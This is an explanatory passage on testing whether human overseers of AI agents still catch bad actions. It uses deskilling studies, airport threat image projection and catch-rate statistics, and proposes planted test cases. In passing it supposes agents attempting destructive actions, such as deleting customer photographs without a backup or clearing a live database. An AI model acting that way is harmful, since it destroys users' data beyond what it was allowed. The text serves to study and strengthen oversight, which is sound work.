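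New agents will also fail in ways that no collection of cases includes. Hintze thought New York fire officers could learn from experienced colleagues how to approach an earthquake, even though few of them are likely to have dealt with many. Similarly, an expert who has never used a particular model can't say which mistakes it tends to make, but she can explain why she would look for a backup before letting it delete 18 gigabytes of customers' photographs.

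## How can an organisation tell whether its overseers still catch errors?

An overseer trained to look for a backup may have stopped looking a year later, after several thousand harmless commands. Her employer can't tell from her approvals, because careful and careless overseers both approve nearly everything. Working with agents may also weaken the knowledge she needs to judge them.

### Why skill may fade

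*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, describes how engineers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Operators used to keep their knowledge of a plant fresh by running it. After years of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may be a beginner again, but she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have had that practice.

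The same could happen with the message queue. The developer may know that password resets go through it because she once wrote the code that puts them there. A colleague who has only approved agents' code may never learn this. Bainbridge did not measure how quickly such knowledge fades, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who use AI.

### Doctors who use AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors,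 who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Something other than lost skill may explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, so they examined 1,382 patients in the second period, including those examined with the AI. The mix of patients or the pace of work may have changed as a result. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas. In its reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, the Polish team described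 its study as a way to generate hypotheses.

Norwegian doctors showed no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI aid. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of patients before they had the aid and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

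Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may last only while doctors are still using AI with other patients. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this less likely. The hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors presumably worked both with and without it, yet their detection rate without it did not decline over three years. But doctors may improve over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

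### Programmers who learn with AI

Newcomers may never acquire the skill that experienced staff risk losing. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from an Anthropic research programme, reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster at the tasks and scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz.

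The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But people chose their own approach, so the seven who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

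The software engineer Sean Goedecke agrees in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people learn less from a task they hand to AI, but says they may also finish more tasks. Someone who learned 75% as much from each task but did twice as many would learn 50% more overall. He also notes that the assistant used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment did not test what people remembered months later.

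*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2025, using the records of 10,419 people who practised on the programming site Codeforces. The study inferred AI use from patterns of practice. People whose patterns looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except those who had reached the teams for two elite contests. However, people who were struggling may have turned to AI more. Better data are scarce. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the largest records of AI use don't include learning outcomes, and experiments that measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants.

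None of these studies followed people who oversee agents. An employer can reasonably worry about skill loss, but it has to test its own overseers to find out whether they are getting worse.

### False bombs in real luggage

A planted case is a known bad action put among real ones to see whether the overseer stops it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used one planted case per person. Airports plant cases continuously, using a technique called threat image projection.

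The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the machine put it there. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image. A screener who misses the false image gets a message saying so.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. To find out how many images a screener must see to get a meaningful score, the researchers measured the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that comes from skill rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners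 missed more than a tenth.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough sorting of people. If a low score could cost someone a job or send them for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula, which fitted their data, predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes a test 1.7 times as long, or about 170 images. Reaching 0.9 takes about 390.

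Screeners who caught more of the planted images were also better at catching real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport had people try to smuggle such items through. Earlier results were less encouraging. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. They also report that Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, got unreliable scores for cabin baggage, possibly because the images were so easy that almost everyone caught them.

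### Planting cases in an agent's work

Suppose an agent asks to clear the shop's test database, and the system that displays the prompt changes "test" to "live" before the developer sees it. If she refuses the request, she has caught the planted error.

Good cases can come from the company's own incidents and near misses, especially those that nobody could undo. They should vary in difficulty, because if everyone refuses a command, the company can't tell from it who is getting worse. As in training, each case also needs a similar but harmless one, such as a request to clear a different test database.

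Changing only the text the developer sees keeps the dangerous command from running, as in Anthropic's experiment. But there is still a real command behind the prompt, so if she approves the altered text, the system could run something she has never seen. It should instead run nothing, tell her this was a test, and show her the real request, much as screeners look at the bag again. The agent should not receive her answer to the planted case, because it might change its plan in response to a refusal it did nothing to cause.

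The people who check most carefully can also spot that a prompt has been altered. If it describes a queue of 3,000 messages but the real queue holds 40, a developer who looks will see the mismatch. Cases that call for a look-up therefore need a copy of the system with matching data, but cases whose danger is visible in the command do not.

Planted cases should arrive at random times, use the usual layout, and fit the work in progress. The employer should stop using a case once colleagues have talked about it. Overseers should know that tests happen, as the airport's screeners did, but not when.

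The record should include false alarms, how long the overseer took to answer, and whether they opened any evidence first. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that drop while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use it for other purposes, and that people may change their behaviour just to score well. Nobody has yet tested these proposals on overseers of agents.

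A team's false-alarm rate helps to explain a fall in its catch rate. Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, from 5% to 1.6%, d′ is still 1.9, so the team can tell bad actions from harmless ones as well as before but now needs more evidence before it refuses one. If the false-alarm rate is still 5%, d′ has dropped to 1.4, and the overseers have either lost knowledge or stopped reading closely. A refresher course on the shop's software might help with lost knowledge, but would do little for overseers who see the danger and approve anyway.

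### How many cases are enough

Suppose an overseer catches 3 of 20 planted cases. Her score is 15%, but her true catch rate, the share she would stop over a very long run of similar cases, could be quite different. If that rate is p, her chance of catching exactly j cases out of n is:

C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases from n. If p were 38%, she would have a 2.5% chance of catching three or fewer out of 20. If p were 3%, she would have about the same chance of catching three or more. The usual 95% interval runs from 3% to 38%.

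| Cases caught | Score | True catch rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 143 of 1,053 (Anthropic's testers) | 14% | 12% to 16% |

A test of 20 cases can show that an overseer is very unlikely to be catching most bad actions, but it is too small to separate a poor overseer from a mediocre one. Even an overseer who catches 18 of the 20 could be missing nearly a third of bad actions in the long run. If a company retrains everyone who catches fewer than 10, about one in eight overseers with a long-run catch rate of 60% would fail through bad luck, and about one in four with a rate of 40% would pass.

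Testing each person properly takes a long time. If the developer answers 100 prompts a day and one of them is planted, she will see 100 planted prompts in about five months. If an automated check handles most requests, she might see only ten prompts a day, and at the same rate of planting, reaching 100 would take about four years. By then the company will have changed models repeatedly. The airport could test individuals better because each screener saw an average of about 1,650 planted images.

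Ten overseers who each see one case a day will together see 100 cases in two weeks, so a team is much easier to test than a person. Each overseer should get different cases, because if all ten people see the same ten, the result depends heavily on how hard those ten are. The team's average can still hide one member who approves everything.

Detecting a change in the catch rate takes more cases than measuring the rate once. To have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, the team would need about 170 cases before and 170 after. A small company could instead run a separate session with many planted cases, but people would know it was a test and bad actions would be common, so they would probably score higher than they do in normal work.

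### What planted cases can get wrong

Some planted cases look fake. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the images projected into cabin bags looked unrealistic. If overseers learn to spot the tests, their scores will rise, but they will be no better at catching real dangers. An employer can check for this by asking a few people to pick out the planted prompts from a mix of planted and real ones. It can also imitate the airport's covert tests by having an agent attempt the bad action in a copy of the system, so that there is no altered text to notice.

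Planting test cases also makes overseers see bad actions more often. If one real action in 1,000 is bad and the company plants one case in every 100, the tests will outnumber the real bad actions ten to one. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are more frequent, so the measured rate will be higher than it would be without the tests. This helps while the planting continues, which is partly why airports use false images. But a company that plants cases for two weeks each year will learn only how alert its overseers are during those two weeks.

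Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling overseers immediately that a case was planted as a test should limit this loss of trust, since they won't blame the agent for it. It also lets them tell tests from real dangers. When an overseer refuses a real attempt to clear the live database, someone still has to find out why the agent tried it.

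The hardest problem is that planted cases cover only the failures someone has thought of. The company can ask outsiders to write new kinds of cases and compare the catch rate on those with the rate on familiar ones. A much lower rate on the new cases would suggest that overseers have learned to recognise the familiar cases but not the underlying danger. The company can also have a second person carefully review a random sample of past approvals, which may turn up failures nobody imagined. In the earlier example of an overseer who approved 939 actions, eight of them bad, a review of 100 approvals would find fewer than one bad action on average. Such reviews can supply ideas for new cases, but they are too small to measure a catch rate.

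### What to do when the catch rate falls

The evidence for rotating overseers is mixed. In an earlier newsletter, CASRA (2018) describes a study of airport checkpoints in which detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. But in the later test already described, security officers kept up their performance for an hour with or without breaks. Rotation makes most sense during busy periods, and it helps only if the replacement knows the system.

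Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. The developer could write a database migration herself every few weeks. Shen and Tamkin's results give some reason to expect she would learn from the errors she ran into. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

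The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. In experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people catch more rare targets but also led to more false alarms. People learned which AI assistant to trust only when they saw the correct answers. Overseers get the correct answer to a planted case within seconds, which seldom happens with ordinary approvals. However, Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't, so their study does not show that the feedback improved performance.

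The European Union requires additional training for airport security screeners whose measured catch rate on projected threats falls below a threshold, according to Buser and colleagues. Article 14 of the AI Act, which will not apply before December 2027, requires providers to enable overseers to detect anomalies, but it does not require anyone to measure how many they catch.
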